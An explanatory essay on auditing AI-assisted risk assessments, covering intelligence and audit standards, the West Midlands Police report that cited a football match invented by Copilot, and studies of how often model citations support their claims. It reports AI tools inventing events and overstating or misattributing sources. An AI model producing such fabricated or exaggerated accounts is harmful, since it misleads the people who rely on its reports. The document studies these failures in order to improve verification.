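# Whether AI-assisted interpretation of risk signals from many sources can be audited

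## What it takes to audit a conclusion drawn from many sources

A risk signal is information that gives reason to think some harm is more or less likely, such as a news report, a company filing or a count of hospital cases. One signal is rarely enough to judge a risk, so people who assess risk gather many, from sources that vary in quality and often disagree, and judge what they mean together. Intelligence and police analysts do this for attacks and public disorder, health agencies for outbreaks, banks for borrowers who may default, and manufacturers for suppliers who may stop delivering. Many of them now use large language models for part of the reading. These programs generate text and can search, summarise and compare documents much faster than a person can.

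Someone must still take responsibility for the assessment. That person can read it and its sources, but cannot follow the computation that led from the sources to the assessment. The question is whether they can still check the conclusion properly.

Interpreting risk signals was hard even before AI was involved. A report of unusual poultry deaths in a farming district, for example, may be the first sign of a virus that will spread to people, or it may be a clerical error. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (Miles, Wakimoto and colleagues, 2025), a review that draws on a project at the Brazilian health institute Fiocruz, calls such ambiguous items "weak signals". Health data are noisy, so a single odd figure seldom justifies an alarm, and a very striking one tends to make people doubt the data. They then look for more evidence, which may be just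 as ambiguous.

Much of the difficulty in intelligence work comes from the volume of material. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence but Not the System Around It* reports that the CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to condense large amounts of publicly available data into summaries, which analysts can then explore through a chatbot. The agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said of new technology, "We have to move fast. We have to be aggressive," according to *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

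In *AI and Expertise*, published in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Martin (a counterintelligence analyst's pen name) describes all intelligence as delegation. Policymakers cannot sit in on another government's deliberations, so they rely on an intelligence service to collect information and interpret it. On that view, an analyst who has a model read the sources is adding a second delegation to one that institutions have had decades to work out how to check.

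### From sources to a conclusion

The workflow is the whole chain of searches, model calls and human steps that turns sources into a conclusion. For example, a manufacturer that buys a valve from one small foreign company might want to know whether that company could fail within the year.

The workflow first searches news sites, company registers, court databases and trade records, and collects perhaps three hundred documents. This leaves out anything it does not search for, and some of the pages it finds will have changed by next month.

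Next, a model or a ranking rule removes duplicates and anything it scores as irrelevant, leaving forty documents. This is the easiest stage to forget, because a discarded article doesn't appear in the final text. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, an analyst at the US Office of Naval Intelligence, warns of selection effects built into the digital platforms that human analysts use, and adds that the pressures these platforms create rarely show up as immediate error. A model that does the filtering adds another layer of selection.

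The model then extracts separate claims, each a single statement that can be checked, such as "the supplier's auditor resigned in March" or "two creditors have sued over unpaid bills." Mistakes at this step are usually ordinary. The lawsuits may concern a different company with nearly the same name, or the resignation may have been a routine rotation.

To combine the claims, the workflow has to detect that three newspapers carried the same wire story, and so count as one source, and that the chief executive's optimistic interview contradicts the accounts. It then rates failure within twelve months as likely and drafts a report with citations, which may well be worded more confidently than the forty documents. A person reviews the draft and either signs it or sends it back.

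Real workflows are less orderly than these seven stages. Miles and colleagues start their list of stages earlier, with deciding what to watch for, and they think AI has little to contribute to that decision because it depends on an organisation's values and priorities. *Emergent Intelligence* (2025), another article in the CIA's journal, proposes that collection, analysis and dissemination should run at the same time and adapt to one another. Several agents (models with a task and tools, working in several steps) may share the work, while another agent, the orchestrator, directs them and assembles the report. The orchestrator may send one of them back to search again halfway through drafting. The seven stages are still worth distinguishing because each can fail in its own way.

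A language model may do the work at any of these stages, and nobody can directly read how it arrives at its answer. The model breaks text into short pieces, turns each piece into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic, which is determined by billions of further numbers called weights. This produces a probability for every piece of text that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training adjusted the weights gradually until the model predicted text well and gave answers its makers wanted. No engineer wrote a rule that a resigned auditor plus two lawsuits indicates trouble. A bank's traditional credit scorecard does contain such rules, such as a fixed number of points deducted for each late payment, and anyone can read them and object. Any equivalent in a language model is spread across the weights. Some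 critics conclude that this opacity rules out any audit of what the model produces.

### What "auditable" means

Here a conclusion is auditable if a competent person who took no part in producing it can check it from the records and sources that the organisation kept. The definition applies to a conclusion together with those records and sources, not to a model on its own, so the same model can contribute to both auditable and unauditable conclusions.

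People often misuse "auditable", most often to mean "accurate". An experienced purchasing employee may have a bad feeling about a valve supplier and turn out to be right, but a feeling leaves nothing to audit. An auditable assessment may put the supplier's chance of survival at 90 per cent, based on good evidence and with every step on file, and the company may still go bankrupt, as one in ten companies with that estimate should.

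Sources can be false as well. During the dispute with Denmark over Greenland, AI-made videos with trustworthy-looking news branding spread reports of events that never happened, including the arrest of 400 Ukrainian refugees in the United States. The security firm SecAlliance put the campaign's audience at about three million, according to *Spies Adopt AI but Doubts Arise About Its Reliability*. If a workflow cited one of those videos, the source would exist and contain the claim, but the claim would still be false. An auditable file would let a reviewer see that the claim rested only on a video.

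If asked why it rated the supplier as it did, a chatbot will produce a fluent account, but there is no guarantee that the account describes the actual computation or that anything in it can be checked. A reviewer can check a cited source without knowing how the model found it. If a model flags a damaging footnote on page 212 of a 400-page filing, the reviewer can read the footnote, even though nobody may be able to explain how the model spotted it.

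Transparency, in the sense of having the system open to view, is also different from auditability. Anyone can download an open-weight model and inspect every weight without learning which articles the workflow read on 3 March. A company that keeps its model secret can still provide a complete record of the workflow's sources and intermediate results.

Reproducing a conclusion is different from auditing it. A workflow with a frozen model, settings and set of documents may return "risk score 7" every time without showing what the score is based on. Another workflow may give slightly different wording each morning because the news has changed, but anyone can still check the saved file from an earlier run.

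### Six questions for a reviewer

With the valve company's report on the desk, a reviewer can ask six different things.

1. Does the source exist, and is the claim in it? The reviewer opens the filing and looks for the resignation. Models sometimes invent things, as with the football match in West Midlands Police's report of October 2025 that no teams ever played. A claim is supported when its cited source states or entails it.
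2. Is anything important missing? Ten correct citations are little comfort if the workflow dropped an eleventh document, in which a bank agreed to refinance the supplier.
3. Does the conclusion follow? Every claim may be right, and a resigned auditor and two lawsuits may still fall well short of making failure likely. Plenty of healthy firms have both.
4. Did these reasons produce it? The report gives the lawsuits as its grounds. The model may in fact have reacted to the supplier's country, or to an anxious phrase in the user's request. An explanation is faithful if it reports what actually produced the output.
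5. Which model or person did each step? If the model that extracted the claims also "verified" them, the second step is worth less than it sounds.
6. Would a rerun give the same result? Models usually pick their words partly at random, and search results shift. A conclusion that comes out as "likely" on three runs and "unlikely" on two should worry whoever has to sign it.

A reviewer can test the conclusion itself by checking whether the sources are reliable, whether anything is missing and whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. In principle, a patient reviewer could do all of this without knowing that a machine was involved. But nobody will open all three hundred documents, so it also matters to test the process by asking whether the stated reasons were the real ones, who or what did each part of the work, and whether a rerun gives the same result. Knowing how the workflow behaved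 helps a reviewer decide where to look and how far to trust the parts they leave unchecked.

A workflow can also pass one check and fail another. It may give a stable answer for bad reasons, or the right answer with one broken citation. Whether someone has audited it is therefore a poor question unless it specifies what the audit checked for.

### How audit works when the interpreter is human

Two American professions have written requirements for making a person's interpretation of evidence checkable. One is intelligence analysis, where the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, sets the rules in directives. Two of these directives are most relevant here.

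ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets nine "tradecraft standards" for finished assessments. A reviewer could use several of them as a checklist. Analysts should identify their sources and describe their quality, including how old the information is and whether someone may be trying to deceive. They should distinguish information from assumptions and judgements, and explain how a judgement would change if an assumption proved wrong. They should also weigh alternative hypotheses and acknowledge significant contrary information. The directive gives numerical ranges for terms of probability, so "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent and "very likely" means 80 to 95. Each agency must run a regular programme that grades its products against these standards, and ODNI runs another across all the agencies.

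Not all nine standards concern checking. The fifth is relevance to the customer, and The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform* complains that listing it so far down may lead some readers to think it a minor concern. That is a fair complaint about usefulness, but an assessment can be fully auditable without being useful to anyone.

The companion rule on citations is Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, which the Federation of American Scientists' list dates to January 2015. An analyst must add an endnote each time a judgement, an estimate or even a confidence level depends on a source. The endnote should cite the most original source available and allow a reader to find it. The source's relevance should be plain to a reader who opens it, or the text must explain it. The directive also strongly encourages a short statement about the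 sources as a group, covering their strengths and weaknesses, which matter most, and which corroborate or conflict with one another. The agency must keep a record of web pages and other sources that may change or vanish, for at least a year. If the assessment covers a stated period, the agency keeps the record for that period or for five years, whichever is shorter.

Directive 206 makes auditing harder in one respect. It tells analysts to avoid exhaustive source lists and forbids supplementary citations that serve only to show how widely they looked. This makes the product easier to read, but a reviewer who has only the finished product cannot tell what the analyst read and set aside, so the question about missing evidence becomes much harder to answer. A software workflow could keep a list of those sources with almost no extra work.

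ODNI has been updating these rules for newer kinds of sources. In December 2024 it issued a standard on publicly and commercially available information that also covers AI-assisted services and generative AI, as MeriTalk's *ODNI Unveils New Open Source Data, AI Services Guidelines* reported. More changes may follow, because the archived page of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* still lists Directives 203 and 206 but carries a notice that all such policies are under review.

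Financial auditors have a stricter rule. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) regulates the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and its standard *AS 1215* governs the file that an auditor must keep. The file must contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand what procedures the team performed, what evidence it obtained and what it concluded, and to determine who did the work, who reviewed it and when. An experienced auditor is defined as someone who understands auditing reasonably well and has studied the company's industry. PCAOB explains that its original proposal adapted a "reviewability" standard from the US General Accounting Office. The experienced-auditor rule appears both in the amended version of AS 1215 that takes effect on 15 December 2026 and in the version before it.

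The standard also requires the auditor to keep information on significant issues that contradicts the final conclusion, along with a record of any disagreement in the team and how the team resolved it. The firm has fourteen days after releasing its report to assemble the file, and must then retain it for seven years. After the fourteen days, staff may add to the file, with a name, a date and a reason, but may not delete anything. An auditor who tested a sample of invoices can describe it by its starting point and interval, for example every fortieth invoice from number 452, so that someone else can draw the same sample. If the file later turns out to be incomplete, the auditor can use an oral explanation to clarify written evidence, but PCAOB does not accept oral explanation as persuasive evidence by itself.

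That last rule also applies well to AI. If a reviewer asks a model to explain its conclusion after the fact, the answer, much like an auditor's oral explanation, may help the reviewer find the evidence but can't replace it.

Of the six questions, these rules cover those about sources, contrary evidence and inference at length, and the audit standard is strict about who did what. The rules hardly mention reruns, apart from the sampling example, and barely address whether the stated reasons were the real ones. Directive 203 does tell analysts to be aware of their own assumptions and reasoning, and to explain what new information or different reasoning led to a changed judgement. But the people who grade the assessment see only what the analyst wrote, and no one can check that against what went on in the analyst's head. Human reasoning is opaque too, since analysts cannot list the brain events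 behind a judgement and may sincerely give reasons that had little to do with it. Both professions took this for granted and built their checks around the product and the file.

Much of the reasoning an analyst could have written down also gets lost. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* says that the hypotheses an analyst considered and the biases weighed in each source usually "do not travel with the document". It argues that AI tools could record every such step and turn the finished report into a searchable log. In that respect an AI workflow could be easier to audit than a person, provided the log describes what really drove the conclusion and somebody has time to read it.

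But auditing AI output differs from auditing a human analyst's work in two ways. An analyst's endnote is weak evidence that the analyst opened the document, because inventing a source is misconduct and could end a career, but a model's endnote provides no such evidence. Standards for human analysts assume this honesty without stating it, so a reviewer of AI output has to check the citations instead. Models also now help to frame the problem before the analysis starts, as Pfaff (2026) notes in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a research note from the US National Intelligence University. A reviewer who looks only at the finished argument may never notice this influence. Pfaff thinks current frameworks do not establish how to audit it, and wants agencies to record prompts, mark AI contributions and keep audit logs.

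ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or Directive 505, already makes some of this policy. It says that the agencies' AI "shall be auditable for performance and compliance", and it requires agencies to track where each model came from and keep data traceable from input to output as far as practicable. Staff must be able to challenge and reject what the AI proposes, and they remain accountable for the analysis. Where relevant, the AI must also let them meet Directives 203 and 206. But "auditable" here describes the system, which can pass its periodic audit even when a particular conclusion it produced has no usable file. The directive also has a large gap because, apart from its section on risk management, it does not apply to an unmodified AI tool that anyone can use free of charge, so long as the agency uses it lawfully and on the same terms as the public.

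## The Birmingham police report of October 2025

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police had to assess the risk of a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa, a local club, and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv, scheduled for 6 November. Serious disorder had surrounded Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier, and the force collected reports about it alongside other signals. The force recommended keeping all Maccabi fans out. One document it wrote to support this recommendation describes an earlier match that never happened, a mistake that came from an AI tool.

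The main public account of the case is a letter to the home secretary from Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) gives preliminary findings based on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of six meetings.

### From the first meeting to the match

For a large event, British police put a "gold" commander in charge of strategy, a "silver" commander in charge of the plan and "bronze" commanders in charge of particular parts of it. The early gold and silver plans for this match allowed for the visiting fans.

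On 1 October, the force held a video meeting with the Dutch commanders who had policed the Amsterdam match. After meeting them and reviewing official Dutch reports, it changed its position on admitting the fans. A terrorist attack on a Manchester synagogue on 2 October made the fixture even more sensitive.

On 7 October, the silver commander briefed Birmingham's safety advisory group, where the council, event organisers and other bodies advise on safety at public events. Cooke reviewed the recording and found nothing materially inaccurate, apart from a colleague's remark about how many Palestinian flags had burned in Amsterdam.

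On 10 October, the gold commander sent the group's chair a letter that contained inaccurate statements and an unbalanced account of how different groups had behaved in Amsterdam.

On 16 October, other officers gave a second oral briefing, which did not repeat the letter's errors. The group confirmed its advice that Maccabi fans should get no tickets, and the chair wrote to Aston Villa the same day.

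That advice drew heavy public criticism. The chair then asked the police to set out their information in writing for another meeting on 24 October, and said the group would rely on the report for "a wholly fresh consideration of the issue". The silver commander's report contained much more material than the oral briefings, but it repeated errors from the letter and added others. One error in the report was a match between Maccabi and the London club West Ham United, supposedly played on 9 November 2023. Aston Villa played Maccabi on 6 November without away fans.

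It is unclear whether the AI search contributed to the fans' ban. The police did not mention the West Ham match at the meeting on 16 October, where the group settled its advice. Cooke says, however, that the inaccuracies would have been in the minds of the gold and silver commanders when they decided what to recommend. For the West Ham match, that could be true only if someone had already run the AI search, and Cooke's letter does not give the date of the search.

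The Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates police misconduct in England and Wales, has given a different account. In an update of 26 August 2026, it said that the briefing of 24 October "underpinned" the decision to ban the fans. The briefing can't have underpinned the original advice, which came eight days earlier, but it may have helped to keep the ban in place when the group reviewed it.

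### Eight errors in one report

Cooke's letter lists eight inaccuracies in the report of 24 October.

| What the police report said | What the inspectorate found | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi's most recent UK match was against West Ham in 2023 | No such match took place | Invented event |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | The Dutch commanders said they deployed 1,200; the 5,000 related to an Israeli national team match in Paris | Figure moved from one event to another |
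| Over 200 of the fans who travelled to Amsterdam had links to the Israeli military | The police had merged several sources and stated the result as fact | Sources conflated |
| 500 to 600 fans targeted Muslim communities the day before the match | Fans targeted individual Muslims and pro-Palestinians, but not residential communities | Evidence overstated |
| These fans tore down Palestinian flags | The Dutch police described one flag being pulled down; official reports record three incidents involving flags | Evidence overstated |
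| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one reported assault on one driver | Evidence overstated |
| They threw members of the public into the river | One Maccabi fan ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group | Victim and attacker reversed |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss | Evidence overstated |

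The invented match is the most embarrassing of these errors but also the easiest to catch, because anyone who looked for the result would have found none. The other seven are all based on something real, so a quick check might well have missed them.

For example, the Dutch commanders told Cooke's inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers at the meeting on 1 October, but in connection with Paris. They would have said yes to a reviewer who asked only whether they had given that figure. The force's records of the Dutch briefing put the Amsterdam deployment at about 2,000. That was also wrong, but it should have stopped anyone from writing 5,000.

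The police report reversed the canal incident, blaming Maccabi fans for something that had happened to one of them. The force had assessed the official Dutch reports, which contained the correct version, but the error remained because nobody compared the final wording with them.

Cooke traced only one of the eight, the West Ham match, to an AI tool. The Home Affairs Committee, the MPs who oversee policing, later published *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026). According to Harris (2026), in *Inaccurate evidence from AI tool led to police pursuing ban*, the committee found that Microsoft's Copilot had led to more of the inaccurate evidence than Cooke had traced to AI, and cited confidential material about some of the key claims. So AI may have played a larger part than Cooke's letter suggests, though outsiders can't check that material.

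Even so, AI is a poor explanation for the report as a whole. People compiled and approved it, and they had sources that contradicted it. All seven errors about Amsterdam made either the disorder or the Maccabi fans' part in it look worse, whereas carelessness alone should have produced some mistakes in the other direction. Cooke's list is a selection, so this pattern is not proof, but it fits his conclusion that confirmation bias had influenced the assessment. He also noted that the force appeared not to have spoken to police in other countries where Maccabi had played more recently.

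### Why the invented match was hard to trace

Showing that the match never happened was easy, but finding out how it got into the report took until January.

Craig Guildford, the chief constable, first gave a different explanation. Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* reports that he told MPs on 6 January 2026, "We do not use AI." He said an officer had searched football intelligence systems for earlier matches, found nothing, and then "basically Googled" them. If the officer did search those systems first, the empty result was correct, because the match had never taken place, but someone treated it as a reason to search elsewhere.

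The wrong explanation could also mislead anyone trying to check the claim. A reviewer who believed it came from Google would look for the web page that contained it, but a chatbot can produce a sentence that appears on no web page.

Cooke's inspectors had heard the same denial from Guildford. But another person at the force told them that the match came from a Copilot search and called it "an AI hallucination". Guildford then wrote to the committee's chair that he had only recently learned of Copilot's role and had not meant to mislead Parliament.

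The evidence for Copilot's part in Cooke's letter is therefore what someone said in an interview. The letter does not cite a saved search or a copy of Copilot's answer. American financial auditors could not base a finding on an oral explanation alone. Here an oral explanation had to take the place of the missing records, and for a while it conflicted with what the force's most senior officer had said.

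### What better records would have answered

The simplest missing record was a reference beside each factual statement in the report. With references, a reviewer could have answered the first of the six questions, whether the source exists and contains the claim. An author who had to cite a source for the West Ham match would have found either nothing or a Copilot answer, and either should have prompted another check. Page references to the Dutch reports would also have exposed the errors about the canal and the injured officers, if somebody had checked them.

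A saved copy of the Copilot search, with its date, the request and the reply, would have shown which person or tool did that step and whether the search came before the advice of 16 October. A reviewer could also have rerun the exact request to see whether the match came up again, but that would have been a weak test because a model can give the same false answer every time.

Nobody recorded the force's call with the Dutch commanders. The officer who attended told inspectors that he took notes by hand, turned them into an email and then disposed of the notes. Cooke read the email, but other documents and people's recollections differed, and he could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it. The notes might have shown whether the mix-up over Paris began during the call or later. They might also have shown what the officer left out of the email, which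 bears on the question of missing evidence.

Some material in the final report never went through the force's intelligence unit, and the bronze commander for intelligence took no part in preparing it. Cooke concluded that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on. With a log of what the unit had checked, the advisory group could have seen which statements came from trained intelligence staff and which did not. Reviewers could use such a log to decide what to check first, though it would not show whether a statement was true.

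Recordings of the advisory group's meetings let Cooke establish what the police said on 7 and 16 October and separate that spoken advice from the later written errors. He could also compare the reasons discussed at the meetings with those the force gave afterwards. The group's advice had rested on several concerns, including the likelihood of protests, but in a video for officers working at the match, the silver commander said that the decisions were "specifically regarding the behaviour of travelling Maccabi fans". Cooke attributed this kind of imbalance to carelessness rather than deliberate distortion.

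That comparison is evidence about whether the stated reasons were the real ones, a question people often raise about AI models. Here the question was about people, and a recording settled only part of it, because political pressure can affect a decision without anyone mentioning it in a meeting. The Independent's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban may have been politically influenced, say MPs* reports the committee's view that Birmingham councillors had a "disproportionate opportunity to exert influence" on the advisory group. Cooke, who was looking at the police, had seen no evidence that political interference influenced any individual officer.

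It is harder to use records to settle whether the conclusion followed from the evidence. If someone had corrected all eight errors, the evidence would still have included real disorder in Amsterdam, a recent terrorist attack and a strong chance of protests in Birmingham. Accurate records would have let people argue from the right facts, but reasonable people could still have disagreed about whether those facts justified excluding every away fan, which Cooke called a "wholly exceptional" step.

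They would also have needed facts that the force did not gather in time. It consulted representatives of the local Jewish community only after it had recommended the ban. It had spoken to the Community Security Trust, a Jewish safety charity, but one of its representatives had warned that he did not speak for the local community. Checking every sentence of the report against its source would not have revealed the missing consultation.

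### The misconduct investigation and the new rules

The IOPC began its investigation in January 2026 and has examined more than 600 pieces of evidence. By its August update, it had told five people that it was investigating their conduct. It says there is an indication that three of them may have committed gross misconduct: a senior officer, a staff member and Guildford, who has since left the force. It is investigating the other two, both senior officers, for possible misconduct.

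The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The senior officer, who played a leading part in compiling the report, allegedly failed to ensure it was accurate. Guildford may have failed to scrutinise it properly. The IOPC will decide at the end of its investigation whether anyone has a case to answer, and it stresses that disciplinary proceedings may not follow.

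The allegations extend from the person who did the search to the person at the top. Several people who never used the AI tool may therefore be blamed for its error, and each of them could have asked where the reference to the West Ham match came from.

The inspectorate published its final report in September 2026. According to Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), the report repeats the finding about Copilot and recommends that chief constables apply robust quality checks to AI-assisted intelligence and risk assessments. It also calls for new guidance that members of safety advisory groups should declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output. West Midlands Police has said it no longer allows AI in similar intelligence work.

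A declaration would have helped with the West Ham match, because the advisory group would have known which statement to distrust. It would have helped much less with errors that people introduced themselves. If the force stops using AI but still writes reports without references, it could make the other seven mistakes again.

Poor records were a wider problem at the force. Joyce (2026), in *Internal Audit Annual Report 2025/26*, found that the quality of record keeping was a common root cause of weaknesses across many of the year's audits. Joyce, who heads internal audit for the force and its elected commissioner, had done no audit work on the football case but took the outside reviews into account. She still concluded overall that she could give "reasonable assurance" about the force's controls and that they were generally working well, in the same year that the force produced a risk assessment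 nobody can trace.

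## Tracing each claim to its source

The Birmingham police report had no references, so nobody could check it line by line. AI research tools usually supply references, often dozens, and a reviewer can follow each one to see whether the source exists and contains the claim. Researchers have found that this check succeeds anywhere from nearly always to less than half the time, depending largely on what they count as success.

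### How to check a report claim by claim

Suppose the report on the valve supplier contains the sentence "The auditor resigned in March after two creditors sued over unpaid bills." A reviewer first has to split it into at least three claims: the auditor resigned in March, two creditors sued over unpaid bills, and the lawsuits came first. Careless splitting produces fragments that nobody can check. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe an AI answer that attached two citations to the single word "novel" and none to the length of a character's coma, which the user had asked about.

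The reviewer then pairs each claim with its citation. Reports often put one citation at the end of a paragraph, and someone must decide which sentences it covers. The software in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) applies the citation to every uncited sentence before it in the passage. *Verifiable by Construction* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies it only to the nearest sentence that makes a claim. If a paragraph makes four claims and ends with one citation that supports them all, it scores four out of four under the first rule and one out of four under the second.

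The reviewer also needs a dated copy of every page the workflow retrieved, including the many it didn't cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 13.3 per cent of the pages its searches returned, and Claude 19.9 per cent.

The saved copy should show how much of the page the model read. Search tools return short extracts, and a model may cite a page after seeing nothing else from it. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, logged two models as they wrote 65 research reports each. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19 per cent of the pages it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2 per cent. Luna worked mostly from extracts with a median length of 585 characters, or about a hundred words. A reviewer needs the full page to check whether the claim is right, and the extract to see what text the model had.

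The last two steps are to find the relevant passage and judge whether it states or entails the claim. Finding it can take longest, especially in a 400-page filing, so a page number and a quotation save a lot of time. The judgement needs more than a yes or no, because a passage may support only part of a claim, or contradict it. One person can check twenty claims this way, but for thousands, researchers usually use another language model as the judge. If several agents wrote the report, a failed check does not show which of them made the mistake. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) addresses this problem.

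### Citation recall and precision

Two fractions summarise the results for a whole report.

Citation recall = claims that their cited sources support ÷ claims that need a citation

Citation precision = citations that contribute support ÷ all citations

Suppose the valve report makes ten claims that need a citation and has twelve citations. Six claims pass, and they have eight citations between them, all useful. (The claim about two lawsuits needs a court record for each.) Four claims fail. One has no citation, one has a citation that supports only half of it, and the other two have three citations between them, none useful. Recall is 6/10, or 0.6. Precision is 9/12, or 0.75, because the citation that supports half a claim also counts as useful.

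A report's author can raise precision or recall without improving the evidence. Deleting the three useless citations raises precision to 1 and leaves recall at 0.6. Deleting the four failed claims instead raises recall to 1. Both fractions also count every claim equally. A reviewer should care much more about a mistake in reporting an auditor's resignation than about a wrong founding date, so the list of failed claims is more useful than the score.

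The names of metrics can also mislead. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) uses "citation recall" for the share of an expert's chosen sources that a model also cited. That measures whether the model found the right documents, which is a different problem from tracing each claim to its source.

### Links that work and facts that don't check out

Onweller and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers tested 14 models on 130 research queries. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with citations. Software then extracted every citation and the text attached to it, fetched the cited page and applied three tests. The first checked whether the link opened. A language model then judged whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and, separately, whether it supported the claim's specific facts, numbers and dates.

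At least 94 per cent of the eleven commercial models' links worked, and at least 80 per cent of their citations led to a page on the right topic. But only 39 to 77 per cent of citations passed the fact check, with GPT-5 Mini scoring lowest and Claude Opus 4.5 highest. The three open models produced a cited report for only 17 to 40 per cent of queries.

These results suggest that clicking a few links is an unreliable way to spot-check a report. GPT-5.4 scored 100 per cent for working links and 94 per cent for relevance, but passed the fact check only 48 per cent of the time. A reviewer who only checked that each page named the right company would have approved nearly all of the citations.

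More searching made the results worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the maximum number of tool calls, meaning searches and similar actions, for two models:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92 per cent throughout. The paper attributes the decline to information overload, in which a model with more material to combine is more likely to attach a fact to the wrong source. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out other explanations. For example, a model that searches more may also make more detailed claims, which are harder to support.

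The fact-check scores may be too low for several reasons. The judge failed a citation if the fact was absent from the page or the judge was uncertain, so a failure doesn't mean the claim was false. It also assessed each citation separately, so if a claim about two lawsuits cites one court record for each, both citations could fail because neither record supports the whole claim. The software also applied each citation to all the uncited sentences before it, so some sentences may have failed against a source the model wasn't citing for them.

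The amount of source text given to the judge also matters. For the relevance test, the judge was given only the first 5,000 characters of each page, less than a thousand words. The paper doesn't mention a similar limit for the fact check. If there was one, a correct claim based on a later part of a long filing would have looked unsupported.

The judge could also be wrong. The team calibrated it by reviewing 50 to 100 of its judgements by hand, which is a small sample for 14 models. The number of queries is not entirely clear either, because every model's success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which would fit about 30 queries per model better than 130.

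These problems make the exact percentages somewhat doubtful. But they probably don't explain the whole gap between how often a cited page is relevant and how often it supports the claim, because the gap is so large.

Shortening the source text can cause errors in writing claims as well as in judging them. When Chaganti gave a small model running on a laptop 1,500 characters of each source it had found, instead of 400, the share of cited claims that their sources supported rose from 0.45 to 0.58. At 1,500 characters, using the expert's chosen sources instead made no difference. For this model, at least, support depended more on the length of the extracts than on the choice of sources.

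### Newer models, and a second look

The models in that test are several generations old. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested six newer ones from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-6 Astra. The models had to say whether anyone had already studied each of 40 research questions. The questions came from newly accepted papers, which Zyskind excluded from the search, so the correct answer was always no.

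The models tended to exaggerate what their cited papers had done. They described a cited paper as answering the question, or coming close, 43 times, and in 34 of those cases an independent check found that the paper differed in several important ways. A risk report could fail in the same way by citing a real article about a supplier's cash problems as if the article had predicted bankruptcy.

The same models caught most of these mistakes when Zyskind asked them to check the papers separately, rejecting 31 of the 34 wrong descriptions. In a larger test with questions adapted from published papers, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions and kept 230 of 245 correct ones. In these tests, having a model check its own work removed most of the errors and few of the correct claims. The check has to be a separate step with the source text supplied, and a workflow that skips it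 leaves in mistakes that would be easy to catch.

### What a quotation check catches

Some checks need no judgement. If the workflow has to supply an exact quotation for every claim, a short script can check whether those words appear in the saved source.

The best models now quote their sources word for word almost every time. *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested three AI tools on 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in Europe. Each tool had to fill in a table with a quotation and page number for every article. A script then searched the articles for the exact quotations and found all 100 of Codex's and all 101 of Claude's. It found 94 of the 101 from Google's NotebookLM, which had altered the wording of the rest.

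In a separate written summary, NotebookLM attributed a sentence to a published article when it came from a referee's comment on the manuscript. Because the sentence was real, only a search of the article itself could reveal the error. The researchers had to look up quotations in the summaries by hand, whereas a script could check every row of the table. A risk workflow could easily produce such a table alongside its report.

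The tools copied text accurately but often mistook a passing mention for a substantial discussion. Of the 102 articles, 84 mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing. Codex classified 79 per cent of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77 per cent and Claude 40 per cent. A risk report would make the same error if it quoted one line about a supplier from a long article on the steel industry and presented the article as an investigation of that supplier.

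A quotation can also be exact and still too short. Zhang and colleagues asked 14 models 222 medical questions, gave them the relevant parts of clinical guidelines, and told them to back each claim with a quotation. These are five of the results, as shares of all the claims each model made:

| Model | Claim has an exact quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | After a search for better passages |
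|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

(The exact-quotation column allows small differences in formatting.) The most common failure was an extra detail that the quotation didn't support. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from the twelfth week, but its quotation supported only the aspirin and the dose, not the week. Less often, a model strengthened a recommendation or applied it to more patients than the guideline did.

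The last column shows that most of the missing support did exist. A language model looked for the missing passages in the guideline sections that each model had read, and the supported share for Claude Opus 5 rose from 37.1 to 85.1 per cent. A reviewer who finds a weak quotation should therefore search the source again before striking out the claim.

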